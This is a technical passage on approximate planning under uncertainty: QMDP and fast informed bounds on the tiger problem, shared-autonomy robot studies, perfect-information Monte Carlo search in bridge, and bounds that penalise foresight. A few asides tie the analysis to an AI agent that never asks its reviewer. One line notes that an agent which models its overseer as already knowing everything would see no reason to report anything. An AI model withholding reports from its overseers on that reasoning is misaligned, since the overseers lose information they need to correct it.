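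The exact solution has to track the belief. What matters is the lead, meaning how many more growls the agent has heard from one side than from the other. Each growl is right with probability 0.85, so with a lead of one the next growl comes from the same side with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. With a lead of two, the agent is wrong about the tiger with probability 0.0225/0.745, or about 0.03, so the safer-looking door pays 10 − 110 × 0.0302 = 6.68 on average. Suppose the agent opens at a lead of two, and write V₀, V₁ and V₂ for the value at each lead:

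- V₀ = −1 + 0.95 V₁
- V₁ = −1 + 0.95 (0.745 V₂ + 0.255 V₀)
- V₂ = 6.68 + 0.95 V₀

The solution is V₀ = 19.4, V₁ = 21.4 and V₂ = 25.1. Opening at a lead of one would be worth 11.9 instead of 21.4, and listening once more at a lead of two would be worth 24.4 instead of 25.1. Neither change improves on the rule, so the achievable value is 19.4.

QMDP follows the same rule. With a lead of one, it values opening the safer-looking door at 0.85 × 200 + 0.15 × 90 = 183.5, which is less than the 189 it assigns to listening, so it listens again. With a lead of two, opening the door is worth 196.7, so it opens it. Its value estimate is almost ten times the reward it will collect, but its decisions are still optimal. An agent using the fast informed bound also opens the door at a lead of two.

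Littman and colleagues pointed out that in some problems QMDP never selects an action that only investigates the state. Hauskrecht adds in a footnote that QMDP may select such actions in other problems, even ones where a fully informed agent never would.

### Why QMDP listens

The future term is 190 for all three actions, so it doesn't affect the choice. QMDP therefore compares only the immediate rewards, which at even odds are −45 for opening a door and −1 for listening. It would make the same choices if the run ended after the next step. *Convex is Back* (Koutas, Hettegger and colleagues, 2025) calculates that an agent with one step left should open a door when the probability that the tiger is behind it is below 0.1, which is also QMDP's threshold.

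QMDP therefore listens because listening carries the smallest penalty while it waits for the state to be revealed, and the quality of the information makes no difference to its estimate. Koutas and colleagues give formulas for the two extremes of hearing accuracy. If the growls carry no information, the agent can do no better than listen at every step, for a total of −1/(1 − γ), which is −20 at a discount factor of 0.95. If the growls always reveal the tiger's door, the agent should listen once and open the other door, for a total of (10γ − 1)/(1 − γ²), or 87.2 at the same discount factor.

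| Probability that a growl is right | Achievable value | Fast informed bound | QMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −20 | 87.2 | 189 |
| 0.85 | 19.4 | 87.2 | 189 |
| 1 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 189 |

The fast informed bound assumes that the agent learns where the tiger was from one growl. This is true when hearing is perfect, so the bound is correct in that case, but it gives the same 87.2 when growls carry no information.

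Koutas and colleagues also trained neural networks on the problem with perfect hearing. In that version, an agent is either certain or has a belief of 0.5, so training gives it no examples of how sure it should be before it opens a door. They then tested the networks with hearing that was right 60%, 80% or 90% of the time. All the networks compared had found the best policy for perfect hearing, but ordinary networks did noticeably worse in these tests than networks trained to have a value function that is convex in the belief.

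### One change makes the agent rash, another makes it idle

QMDP listens only because the alternatives score lower, so changing their rewards can stop it from listening even when listening is still worthwhile. Suppose the penalty for opening the tiger's door is 10 instead of 100. At even odds, opening a door then averages 0, so QMDP scores opening at 190 and listening at 189. The agent opens a door at random, the tiger moves, and the agent faces the same choice again. Its expected total is 0. An agent that listens once before each opening averages 7 per door opened, for an expected total of 5.65/0.0975, or about 57.9, which is the best achievable.

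Suppose the loss is 100 again and the agent can also "wait", an action that has a reward of 0 and reveals nothing. QMDP values waiting at 0.95 × 200 = 190, against 189 for listening and 145 for opening a door, so the agent waits. Waiting leaves the belief at 0.5, so the agent waits at every step and earns 0, though it always expects to earn 190. The achievable value is still 19.4, because waiting only delays the reward.

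| Version | Score of a door | Score of listening | Score of waiting | What QMDP earns | Achievable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 145 | 189 | – | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Tiger takes only 10 | 190 | 189 | – | 0 | 57.9 |
| Standard with a free wait | 145 | 189 | 190 | 0 | 19.4 |

The agent would also wait if it lost 0.5 each time it waited, and it would then lose 10 in total. A deadline wouldn't help either. The agent in the previous section that kept putting off a risky attempt would make it at the last moment, because it had nothing to lose by trying. Here, the agent loses nothing by waiting at the last step and loses 45 on average by opening blind, so it lets the deadline pass.

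The fast informed bound doesn't help either. When the problem includes a free wait action, it scores waiting at 97.4 and listening at 96.4, because it assumes the agent knows the previous state whatever action it took there. The bound does account for the value of observing a change. For example, after opening a door, the agent must still listen again to find out where the tiger went, so the bound's estimate is 87.2 rather than 189.

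Q_FIB assigns no value to learning a hidden fact that never changes. In that case, knowing the previous state is the same as knowing the current one, so the formula for Q_FIB reduces to the one for Q_MDP. The same holds whenever the effects of actions are deterministic, as in the text adventure described earlier. A reviewer's settled preference is a fixed fact, so Q_FIB gives an agent that has to guess that preference no more reason to ask than Q_MDP does.

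Looking further ahead can help if the planner updates the belief properly along the way. Hauskrecht describes controllers that do this for one step, then use the approximate value of the resulting belief. One step isn't enough in the tiger problem with a free wait, because a single growl never makes opening a door look better than waiting. Listening therefore scores 179.5 and waiting 180.5. A two-step lookahead includes cases where two growls from the same side justify opening a door, so listening scores 174.0 and waiting 171.5. If the agent plans two steps ahead each time it acts, it listens until one side leads by three growls, then opens the other door, and earns about 16.3 of the achievable 19.4. Problems with weaker evidence need more steps of lookahead because it takes more observations to change the best action.

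Hauskrecht's experiment used a maze of 20 rooms, which the exact methods of the time couldn't solve. The robot drifts off course in 30% of its moves, and two of its six actions only check for walls, using sensors that are sometimes wrong. A check earns 2 points, a move that doesn't hit a wall earns 4, and reaching the target room earns 150. Over 2,000 simulated runs, controllers based on the fast informed bound earned more points on average than those based on QMDP, and looking one step ahead tended to improve performance. Hauskrecht stresses that no theorem guarantees either advantage. Neither helps in the free wait example.

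### What decides whether the planner looks first

QMDP's choice is easier to predict from what a fully informed agent would lose by taking each action:

loss(b, a) = Σ b(s) [ V_MDP(s) − Q_MDP(s, a) ].

QMDP takes the action with the smallest average loss. In the tiger problem at even odds, the average loss is 55 for opening a door, 11 for listening and 10 for waiting without a penalty. The loss from an action that leaves the state unchanged is its immediate penalty plus the loss from a one-step delay, which here is 5% of 200, or 10. QMDP therefore gathers information when this total is smaller than the average loss from every other action. The comparison leaves out the value of the information to an agent that doesn't see the state.

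If the agent with two versions of its work submits one without knowing which the reviewer prefers, it loses 0.5 on average. With no discounting and a penalty of 0.1 for asking the reviewer, an agent using QMDP asks. If it can also pause without penalty, it pauses instead, because QMDP assumes the agent will know the preference at the next step.

Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, make the stronger claim that QMDP, hindsight optimisation and other planners built on MDP solvers will never take an informative action. They define an informative action as one that changes only the belief and is never part of the best policy for a fully informed agent. They state a theorem that if the expected value of the information is at least the penalty for taking the action, these planners fall short of the optimum by at least the difference. They recommend caution with these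 planners wherever such an action exists, which a designer can check without solving the whole POMDP.

The theorem's definition of the value of information has a problem. Arora and colleagues define it as the expected optimal value after the observation minus the optimal value before it. But the optimal value before the observation already includes the option of making it. Under this definition, the value of information can never exceed what the agent gives up to make the observation, so the shortfall the theorem guarantees is never more than 0.

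Their version of the tiger problem shows this. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 100, opening the other gives 0, and opening either ends the game. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and always identifies the safe door. The optimal value is 99 before listening and 100 after it, so the difference equals the penalty for listening. A useful comparison would subtract the value of the best plan that doesn't listen, which is 50. That gives 100 − 50 − 1 = 49, the expected loss from opening a door without listening.

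Whether QMDP would open a door blindly is a separate question, and the example doesn't support the claim that it would. Arora and colleagues write the planner's rule as

a = argmaxₐ Σ b(s) [ max over π of Q^π(s, a) ],

where π is the policy that a fully informed agent follows after action a. Listening scores −1 + 100 = 99 in both states. Opening the left door scores 0 in one state and 100 in the other, for an average of 50, and the right door does the same. The rule therefore selects listening, and its estimate of 99 is exactly right, because perfect hearing really does reveal the state after one step. Their text has the rule opening a door with an estimated value of 100. That is the average for an agent that knows the tiger's position before it chooses, and neither door has that score.

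The claim does hold in their second example, but only just. A drone starts at the centre of a three-by-three grid and must find a car in one of the other eight cells. It gains 100 points for entering the car's cell and loses 1 for each other move, and the run ends when it returns to the centre. It can also climb, see where the car is and come back down, losing 2 points in total. A drone that knew the car's position would score 98 on average, so one that climbs first scores 96.

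QMDP assumes the drone will learn where the car is after its first move. Under that assumption, flying north first wastes no steps if the car is in one of the three northern cells, two if it is directly west or east or in a southern corner, and four if it is directly south. The average loss is 12/8 = 1.5, which is less than the penalty of 2 for climbing, so QMDP scores flying north at 96.5 and the drone does that without climbing first. Arora and colleagues calculate that it then earns 34.125 on average, almost 62 less than if it had climbed first. If the penalty for climbing were below 1.5, QMDP would make the drone climb. Climbing counts as informative under their definition in both cases, so a designer can't predict from the definition alone what QMDP will do.

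Their explanation instead fits planners that sample possible states, find the best action for an informed agent in each, and choose the most common one. In the tiger problem, each door is the best choice in half the samples and listening is never the best, however small its penalty. An agent trained only to copy an informed agent's actions also fails to listen, because none of its examples show listening. If it opens a door at random at every step of the standard problem, it loses an average of 45 each time, for a total of −900. QMDP listens in the same situation because it averages the informed agent's values for each action, and listening is a close second in both states. The informed agent's choices show only the best action in each state.

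### When the user's commands reveal the goal

Assuming that the state will soon be known does little harm if the agent will learn it whatever it does. The packet router in the previous section, for example, sees each packet arrive regardless of what it sends first. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) uses this property for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot adds its own motion to help, and the hidden state is which object the person wants. The paper uses the names QMDP and hindsight optimisation for the same method, which works here because it treats only the goal as uncertain.

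At each step the robot receives the user's command and updates its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule, using a model in which users are more likely to give commands that bring the arm efficiently to their goal. It then chooses the motion with the lowest expected remaining cost over the possible goals, repeating the calculation 50 times a second. If every likely object lies ahead, the robot moves forward before identifying which one the user wants.

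Javdani and colleagues update the robot's belief about the user's goal using only the user's commands, not the motion the robot adds. If the robot treated its own movement towards an object as evidence, it would become more confident that the object was the goal simply because it was already heading there.

The robot can also get stuck, like the tiger agent that can wait without penalty. When its hand is midway between two equally likely objects, no motion helps with both, so it gives no assistance until the user pushes the joystick and reveals the goal. A robot that valued information might instead move the arm to where the user's commands for different goals would differ most. Javdani and colleagues argue against this, citing earlier work in which people found it frustrating to be treated by a system as a source of answers.

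The studies compared the proposed method with a "predict-then-act" robot, which helps only once it is confident of a single goal. Participants in each study used every method being compared.

| Task | People | Compared with | Main results for the QMDP robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping one of three objects | 10 | Predict-then-act | Faster, with less joystick input; users felt less in control |
| Spearing one of three bites of food | 23 recruited, 22 analysed | Predict-then-act, direct control, full autonomy | More successes, less time and less input than predict-then-act or direct control |
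| Wrapping gifts alongside a robot | 28 | Predict-then-act, fixed order | Less idling and less time in collision; mixed results for total time |

The feeding task shows most clearly what the robot gains by acting on an uncertain belief. Turning the fork to point downwards was the hardest part, and it came at the start, when any of the three bites could be the goal. The QMDP robot could help at once because all three required the same turn. The predict-then-act robot took 29.4 seconds on average to first become confident, and it assisted only 31% of the time. Users ranked it below the QMDP robot. The fully autonomous robot was faster than either, but it chose the bite itself, and one user complained of not getting the marshmallow they wanted.

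In the simpler grasping task, users tended to prefer the predict-then-act robot even though it was slower, but the difference was not statistically significant. All ten participants had experience in robotics, so the result may not apply to other users.

In the gift-wrapping task, the person tied ribbons around four boxes while the robot stamped them, and the robot had to stay away from the box the person was working on. In the researchers' model, the robot's movements couldn't reveal the person's next choice, so a planner that valued information would have had no reason to move differently. The results for total time were mixed because the predict-then-act robot could use a better motion planner once it was confident.

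The comparison supports acting on the whole belief over waiting for a confident guess. But none of the robots in these studies deliberately gathered information, so the comparison doesn't measure what they lost by never asking or testing. Javdani and colleagues cite earlier work in similar domains in which the same approximation performed about as well as methods that plan to gather information.

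The feeding robot also had trouble because its belief did not include the location of each bite. It located the bites with a camera and treated the result as certain. When the camera was slightly wrong, users tried to correct the fork's position, but the robot kept moving the fork back because their commands could change only its belief about which bite they wanted, not its estimate of where that bite was.

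## Choosing one action for situations the agent cannot tell apart

QMDP and hindsight optimisation both make the agent choose its first action without knowing the hidden facts, but value every later action as if it knew them. Bridge programs have used the same shortcut since the 1990s. In a card game, the agent's opponents also know things it doesn't, which leads to a second error that doesn't arise in the tiger problem.

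### Dealing the unseen cards at random

Game researchers call the shortcut perfect-information Monte Carlo search, or PIMC. The program chooses a card as follows:

1. Deal the unseen cards at random to the other players, in a way that fits the play so far.
2. For each card the program could play now, work out the result if everyone then played perfectly with all hands face up.
3. Repeat with more deals, average the results for each card, and play the card with the highest average.

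The method is fast because good solvers exist for bridge when all cards are visible. Cazenave and Ventos report in *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (2019) that a move takes about 0.1 seconds with 20 deals.

*Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) describes how PIMC improved computer bridge. Matthew Ginsberg, who called earlier bridge programs "hopelessly weak", introduced GIB in 1998. By 2001 it was arguably the strongest bridge program in the world and roughly as good as human experts. Most of its strength came from PIMC, though Ginsberg added other techniques to correct the method's errors.

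Sampling more deals does not remove those errors. *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1996) argues that any method of this kind must play suboptimally because of two distinct problems, strategy fusion and non-locality.

### A later guess that looks free

Strategy fusion is the error of letting a plan choose different actions in situations the agent cannot tell apart. In a made-up card game, an opponent's queen is equally likely to be on the left or on the right. The agent can take a safe result worth 0.8 or guess where the queen is, which scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. It can also first play a card from another suit, which reveals nothing about the queen, and guess on its next turn.

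| Play now | Queen on the left | Queen on the right | PIMC's average | Achievable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe card | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Guess left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guess right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Another suit, then guess | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

PIMC correctly scores an immediate guess at 0.5, because it has to make the same guess in every deal. It scores a guess made one turn later at 1, because it solves each deal separately and guesses right each time. The program therefore plays the other suit and gives up 0.3 on average. On its next turn it scores both guesses at 0.5, but by then the safe card may no longer be available.

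Cazenave and Ventos show the same thing in a real bridge hand. The declarer, who plays both their own cards and their partner's, holds every high spade except the queen. To win all four spade tricks, the declarer must finesse, which here means betting that a particular opponent holds the queen. The finesse always works when all the cards are visible, so PIMC rates the four tricks as certain, although the true chance is about 50%. Overestimating tricks this way can also lead a program to bid too high.

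The best play in this hand is to start with other suits, because the cards the opponents play may show how their spades are divided. PIMC may do this by chance, but it assigns no value to the information because its estimate is already 100%.

According to Long and colleagues, such an overestimate causes a wrong move only if the later choice has opposite results in different deals and some other move is worth more than the guess's true value.

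### When an opponent's move is evidence

When all cards are open, the value of a position depends only on what can happen from there on, but when some are hidden, it can also depend on moves the opponents could have made elsewhere in the game. This non-locality arises because opponents use information that the agent lacks to steer towards positions that suit their cards.

Long and colleagues illustrate this with two possible deals. In the first, the opponent can win at once. In the second, that move would lose at once, so the opponent lets the agent play instead. An agent that gets a turn can therefore conclude that it is in the second deal. A program that keeps sampling both deals equally doesn't use this information and may choose its reply at random.

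GIB made such a mistake in a hand that Cazenave and Ventos describe. One opponent led the ace of diamonds and then a small club. A good declarer would infer that this opponent did not hold the queen of clubs, but GIB did not make the inference and finessed against the queen anyway. Bayes' rule can handle such evidence, but only with a model of how the opponent chooses cards. Sampling every deal that fits the rules of the game does not include such a model.

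Non-locality can also occur inside the search, even after strategy fusion is removed. In another example from the same paper, three deals are equally likely, and an opponent who sees all the cards chooses between two positions, D and E. At D the agent can play a card that wins only in deal 1 or a card that wins only in deals 2 and 3. At E its best card wins only in deal 1.

Playing the first card is the better plan, even though the second card looks better at D alone, where it wins in two deals out of three. If the agent plans to play the second card, the opponent will choose D in deal 1 and E in the other two, and the agent will lose in all three. If it plans to play the first card, it wins in deal 1 whichever position the opponent chooses, which gives it a one-third chance of winning instead of none.

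### Why the method still played well

Long and colleagues wanted to explain how a method with two known errors could play at expert level. They couldn't feasibly compute how often the errors occur in a full card game, so they looked for simpler properties that make harmful errors more likely. They identified three, all of which can be estimated by playing random moves to the end of the game.

| Property | What it measures | Skat and hearts | Kuhn poker |
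|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf correlation | How often the last choice makes no difference to the result | 0.8 to nearly 1 | 0.5 |
| Bias | How often one particular player wins when the last choice makes no difference | Varies widely | 0.5 |
| Disambiguation | How fast the set of possible deals shrinks between a player's turns | About 0.6 | 0 |

Skat and hearts are trick-taking games like bridge, in which every card played rules out some possible deals. Kuhn poker is a simple form of poker with a three-card deck, in which players see no hidden card until the betting is over.

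The researchers generated artificial two-player games with different values of these properties. Each game lasted eight moves, with two options per move and 64 possible deals. For each setting, they generated 10,000 games and had PIMC play each one from both sides against a near-equilibrium opponent. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A win scored 1 and a loss −1.

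PIMC did worst when leaf correlation was low. Long and colleagues think this is probably because PIMC always treats the critical decision as still to come, so its early moves appear not to matter. This would be the same mistake as in the example, repeated throughout the game. Bias had a small effect, with PIMC doing somewhat better in more lopsided games.

The effect of disambiguation was less obvious. PIMC lost little when almost nothing was revealed, but so did a player that moved at random, because luck decided most of those games. PIMC lost the most when disambiguation was moderate. Its advantage over random play grew as more was revealed. Near maximum disambiguation it played very well, because its assumption that the cards would soon be known was almost true.

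Based on the artificial games, PIMC should lose about 0.1 per game to an equilibrium player and gain 0.4 over random play in games with the measured properties of skat. A separate test on real skat endgames also found small losses. About 15% of games were still undecided with three tricks left, and in 3,000 of these, PIMC's mistakes lost it 0.42 tournament points per deal. Across all deals, including those already decided, this comes to 11.3 points in a 180-deal tournament, where the standard deviation is 778. The test doesn't measure mistakes made before the last three tricks.

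In Kuhn poker, the measured properties predicted that PIMC would do poorly and offer little improvement over random play. But against an equilibrium opponent, it did as well as an equilibrium player would, winning 0.056 bets per game when it moved second, while a random player lost 0.130. PIMC did poorly only against an opponent that knew its strategy and exploited it, losing 0.166 bets per game from the same seat. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a good record against an equilibrium player doesn't rule out such losses in other games.

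The agent that must submit one of two versions of its work faces a problem closer to poker than to skat on these measures, because its last choice decides the result and nothing reveals the reviewer's preference before it submits.

### Sharing one decision across deals

The remedies differ in which error they repair and in how much computation they add.

| Method | Strategy fusion | Non-locality | Added computation |
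|---|---|---|---|
| Information-set tree search | Repairs it for the agent's own moves inside the tree | Does not address it | Each decision needs simulations from many deals |
| Extended PIMC | Repairs it for the first d moves | Does not address it | The number of move sequences grows exponentially with d |
| αμ | Repairs it for the agent's first M moves | Repairs it within the search, if opponents see all cards | About 13 times PIMC's time per move at M = 3 |

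An information set is the set of all states that a player cannot tell apart. Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse (2012), in *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search*, build a search tree whose nodes are information sets instead of single states. The search repeats these steps until time runs out:

1. Draw one deal that fits what the agent knows.
2. Move down the shared tree, choosing at each node among the moves that are legal in this deal.
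3. On reaching a move that the search has not yet tried there, add it to the tree and finish the game, for example with random moves.
4. Add the final result to the record of every move on the path, then draw a new deal.

The usual rule for step 2 picks the move with the highest value of

J(a) = V(a) + C √(log N / n(a)),

where V(a) is the average result of move a so far, N is the number of visits to the node and n(a) is the number of those visits that chose a. The second term favours moves that the search has rarely tried, and the constant C sets how strongly.

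In the queen example, playing another suit leads to the same node in both deals. The records for "guess left" and "guess right" at that node each combine wins from one deal with losses from the other, so both average 0.5. The delayed guess therefore scores 0.5, and the search chooses the safe card. PIMC scores it 1 because it keeps a separate record for each deal.

The repair doesn't extend to the other players. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (Goodman, 2019) found that the method plays Hanabi very badly, however much time it has. In this cooperative game, players see everyone's cards except their own and spend limited tokens on hints to one another. Suppose Ann can see that Bob holds a playable red two. Every deal that Ann's search draws contains that card, so the simulated Bob learns that playing it always scores, whether or not Ann gives him a hint,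 and hints seem worthless. Goodman's program instead redraws each player's hidden cards whenever that player moves in the search, using only what that player knows. It won a Hanabi competition in 2018. An agent that modelled its overseer as already knowing everything the agent knew would likewise see no benefit in reporting anything.

The same leak also prevents bluffing. In a small game of Liar's Dice, a player who has rolled a one considers claiming a two. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2023), in *Mixture of Public and Private Distributions in Imperfect Information Games*, point out that every world the player samples contains the one, so the simulated opponent exposes the lie every time. They suggest sometimes sampling worlds that need only be consistent with what both players have seen, although this increases the number of worlds to cover.

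### Postponing the moment when the cards are known

PIMC assumes that the hidden cards become known after one move. The same researchers propose moving that point further away in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024). Their method, Extended PIMC, takes a depth d and works as follows:

1. Draw a deal that fits what the agent knows.
2. Play d random moves in that deal, and record which of the resulting positions each player can't tell apart.
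3. Estimate the value of the last position with an evaluator for games with open cards.
4. Repeat, building up a small game of d moves in which each end position has an average score.
5. Solve this small game with a method that chooses one strategy per information set.

With d = 1 this is ordinary PIMC. With d = 2 the small game includes the delayed guess about the queen, so its value falls from 1 to 0.5. But if the agent could postpone the guess for one more turn, the guess would lie beyond the small game and the value would return to 1. The depth must therefore be large enough to include the turn when the agent has to guess. In a card game that turn always comes, because the players run out of cards, but it may never come in a task where the agent can wait without penalty.

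Arjonilla and colleagues count the information sets in which a plan's action depends on the hidden cards. They prove that this count never rises as the depth d increases, that if it isn't already 0, some greater depth lowers it, and that in a finite game it reaches 0 when d covers the whole game. But at that depth the planner must solve the entire game with hidden cards, which is the computation PIMC was meant to avoid. With ten options per move, there are 10 sequences at depth 1 and 1,000 at depth 3. The proofs cover the number of affected decisions, but not how much reward the agent loses because of them.

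The experiments covered five games, with 500 matches per test against PIMC limited to one second per decision. In two of the games, a trick-taking card game and Battleship on a three-by-three grid, both players see most of what happens, and greater depth brought no improvement. Greater depth generally helped in the other three, Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, Dark Hex and Dark Chess, where players can't see some or all of the opponent's pieces. With 100 seconds per decision, Extended PIMC won about 80% of its Dark Chess matches at depth 3, 65% at depth 2 and 45% at depth 1. Depth 1 is ordinary PIMC, so ordinary PIMC gained nothing from having 100 times as much computing time as its opponent. With 1,000 seconds, depth 3 won nearly every match of Dark Chess and Dark Hex. It also had a higher win rate than information-set tree search in all three games with hidden pieces.

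More depth did not always help. In Dark Hex, depth 2 did about as well as depth 1, even with 1,000 seconds. In Dark Chess, depth 2 did worse than PIMC against an opponent that used information-set tree search. Arjonilla and colleagues suggest that the strategy produced by the error may have happened to work well against that opponent.

These results don't isolate the effect of removing strategy fusion. In the comparison of depths, the evaluator finished each game with random moves instead of perfect play. Random moves don't use information about the hidden cards, so in the queen example this version of PIMC would correctly score the delayed guess at 0.5. Some or all of the gain at depth 3 could therefore come from looking further ahead. Comparing depths with a perfect-play evaluator would separate the two effects. The researchers tried this evaluator, which did better in a small version of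 Dark Hex and worse in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, but they didn't report a comparison across depths.

### Keeping a result for every deal

Cazenave and Ventos address both errors by postponing the averaging. Their program, αμ, gives each plan a list with one entry per deal, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. On the agent's turn, αμ keeps every list unless another does at least as well in all deals. On the opponents' turn, it takes the lower result in each deal, because Cazenave and Ventos assume the opponents can see the cards.

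In the example with positions D and E, αμ keeps both [1 0 0] and [0 1 1] at D. Combining each with [1 0 0] from E gives [1 0 0] and [0 0 0], so αμ keeps the plan that wins in deal 1. PIMC with strategy fusion removed would have discarded that plan at D, where its average was lower. αμ eliminates both errors if the search reaches the end of the game and covers every deal, and if the opponents see all the cards. Real bridge opponents don't see all the cards, so αμ can be too pessimistic.

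Looking three of the agent's own moves ahead took 18.7 seconds per move without optimizations and 1.2 seconds with shortcuts that don't change the chosen move. The gain in play was small. On 500 evenly balanced deals, with 20 sampled worlds per decision, PIMC made its contract 60.2% of the time and αμ 62.0%. Giving PIMC 40 worlds instead of 20 raised its score to 62.4%, so this evidence suggests that using the extra computation for more samples works about as well. *Optimizing αμ* (2021) notes a similar trade-off for recursive Monte Carlo search, which uses PIMC to simulate the rest of the game. The recursive search improves on PIMC in skat and bridge but takes much longer.

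The gain is much larger on positions where hidden cards are known to matter. In *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (1998), Frank, Basin and Matsubara tested programs on bridge problems from an expert text. Monte Carlo sampling solved 66% of them, while a search designed for hidden information solved over 95%. In the αμ experiment, by contrast, looking three moves ahead changed only 276 of 13,000 decisions.

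## Checking and correcting an inflated estimate

The remedies for card games change how a program searches. A designer can also leave the planner unchanged and measure how much its estimate exceeds what its policy actually achieves.

### Simulating the policy without hindsight

The basic check is to run the chosen policy many times in simulation, giving it only the information it will have in use. The simulator needs the hidden state to generate observations and rewards, but the policy must receive only the observations. Apart from sampling error, the average reward is a lower bound on the achievable value, because the best policy earns at least as much as this one. The hindsight value, or another optimistic estimate such as QMDP's, provides the upper bound:

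average simulated reward ≤ V* ≤ optimistic estimate.

If the two bounds nearly meet, the policy is close to the best possible and the estimate is close to correct. *Information Relaxation Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli, 2017) calls such a pair of bounds a "certificate" of near-optimality.

A wide gap is harder to interpret. In the standard tiger problem, QMDP's estimate exceeds what its policy earns by about 170, yet the policy is optimal. With a free wait action, the gap is 190 and the policy earns nothing. The check shows how much the planner overrates its own policy, but not how much of the gap a better policy could close. To find that out, the designer needs either a better policy, which raises the lower bound, or a less optimistic estimate, which lowers the upper bound.

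Both bounds also depend on the same model of the world. If growls are more accurate in the simulator than in reality, the simulated reward may be more than any real agent can earn.

### Charging the planner for foresight

Brown and colleagues lower the upper bound by charging the informed planner a penalty for using information that a real policy would not have. The penalty must average zero for every policy without foresight. In the coin example, let the penalty be the payoff minus 0.5:

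| Call | Payoff | Penalty | Payoff minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A real caller is right half the time, so the penalties average to zero and the expected total stays at 0.5. The informed caller now also gets 0.5 on every toss, so the upper bound falls from 1 to exactly 0.5.

A penalty of the wrong size still gives a valid bound, but a looser one. Halving the penalty gives a bound of 0.75. Doubling it brings the bound back to 1, because a correct call is then worth 0 after the penalty and a wrong call is worth 1, so the informed caller deliberately calls every toss wrong.

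The penalty must average zero for each possible call, so it must reflect the true odds. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the right penalty is the payoff minus 0.9 for calling heads and the payoff minus 0.1 for calling tails. This gives a bound of 0.9, which is the achievable value. Subtracting 0.5 in both cases would make the penalty average 0.4 for a real caller of heads and give a false bound of 0.5.

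In a task with many steps, the planner pays a penalty after each action. Let W(b) be an approximate value for belief b with the remaining steps. Without discounting, the penalty for taking action a at belief b and arriving at belief b′ is

penalty = W(b′) − E[ W(b′) | b, a ].

This is the amount by which the new belief is better than the agent could have expected when it acted. Subtracting it leaves the expected reward of every real policy unchanged, and adding foresight afterwards can't lower the maximum, so the result is an upper bound for any choice of W. If W is the optimal value function, the bound equals the achievable value, and the informed planner gets the same total in every sampled future. The designer can't compute that function, but a good approximation should give a tight bound from few samples.

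Brown and colleagues tested the method on an inventory problem with unknown, changing demand and on pricing financial options when volatility and interest rates vary. They report tight bounds with relatively little extra computation. For problems with a convex structure, *Information relaxations, duality, and convex stochastic dynamic programs* proposes penalties based on linear approximations of W. With these penalties and perfect information, each sampled future is a deterministic convex problem.

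### Penalties when the state is hidden

Computing rewards from the agent's belief instead of the true state removes part of the inflation in a POMDP without any penalty. In an example from Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli, the state is equally likely to be good or bad, and observations carry no information. The agent can stay or switch, and earns 1 if the state is then good. A planner that sees the state always ends in the good one, so it values the task at 1. If it instead receives the average reward under the agent's belief, it gets 0.5 whatever it does, which is the achievable value.

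Good penalties are harder to compute. If the informed planner tracks the true state, each sampled future is easy to solve, but the penalty depends on the belief, and the belief depends on every action so far. With five actions and ten steps, the planner has to consider almost 10 million action sequences. If the planner tracks the belief instead, each penalty is easy to compute, but the planner has to solve a problem over a continuous space with almost as many dimensions as there are states.

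Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli avoid both difficulties by fixing the sequence of observations in each sample. They generate the sequence with a reference policy, then use probability weights to account for other actions. For example, if another action would have made the next observation twice as likely, later rewards count double. The planner then needs only one belief per step in each sample.

For W, they use the optimistic estimates from the earlier sections, including QMDP and the fast informed bound. They show that these estimates meet a condition that guarantees the corrected bound is no looser than the original estimate. They also use an estimate they call Lag-2, in which the agent learns each state two steps late.

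The main test is a maze with 23 open squares. A robot starts on a random square and has ten moves to reach the goal. Its sensors miss a wall with probability 0.1 and report one that isn't there with probability 0.05, and a move succeeds with probability 0.89. The reward is 1 if the robot ends at the goal and 0 otherwise, so every value is a probability of success.

| Estimate used | Success of its policy in simulation | Upper bound from the estimate | Upper bound with the penalty |
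|---|---|---|---|
| QMDP | 91.73% | 93.82% | 92.42% |
| Fast informed bound | 91.84% | 93.04% | 92.22% |
| Lag-2 | 91.96% | 92.64% | 92.06% |

The best upper bound, obtained with the penalties, applies to every policy. It shows that the QMDP policy was already good, at most about 0.33 percentage points below the optimum. QMDP's own estimate would have shown only that the shortfall was at most 2.09 points.

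The Lag-2 calculation took almost four hours on a laptop, compared with about seven minutes for each of the other two. Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli note that far fewer runs than the 50,000 they simulated would have been accurate enough. They used the same runs for both bounds when measuring the difference between them, which removes most of the noise. The difference had a standard error of 0.002 points, compared with 0.038 for the success rate.

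In their other test, users share a communication channel without knowing how many packets are waiting. The gap between the bounds was widest when about 0.7 new packets arrived per time slot. The controller can infer that the queue is nearly empty when few packets arrive and nearly full when many do, so foresight helps most at rates in between, where the state is hardest to guess.

### Revealing the state two steps late

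A less optimistic starting estimate helps even without penalties. The tighter informed bound, which Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, introduced for tasks with no fixed end, uses the same two-step delay as Lag-2. The fast informed bound has a delay of one step. The new formula is

Q_TIB(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ Σₒ maxₐ′ Σ b(s) Pr(o | s, a) Q_TIB(bₛₐₒ, a′),

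where the inner sum runs over the old states s. The belief bₛₐₒ is what the agent would believe if it had known that the state was s, then taken action a and observed o. There are only finitely many such one-step beliefs, so the planner can compute the bound as follows:

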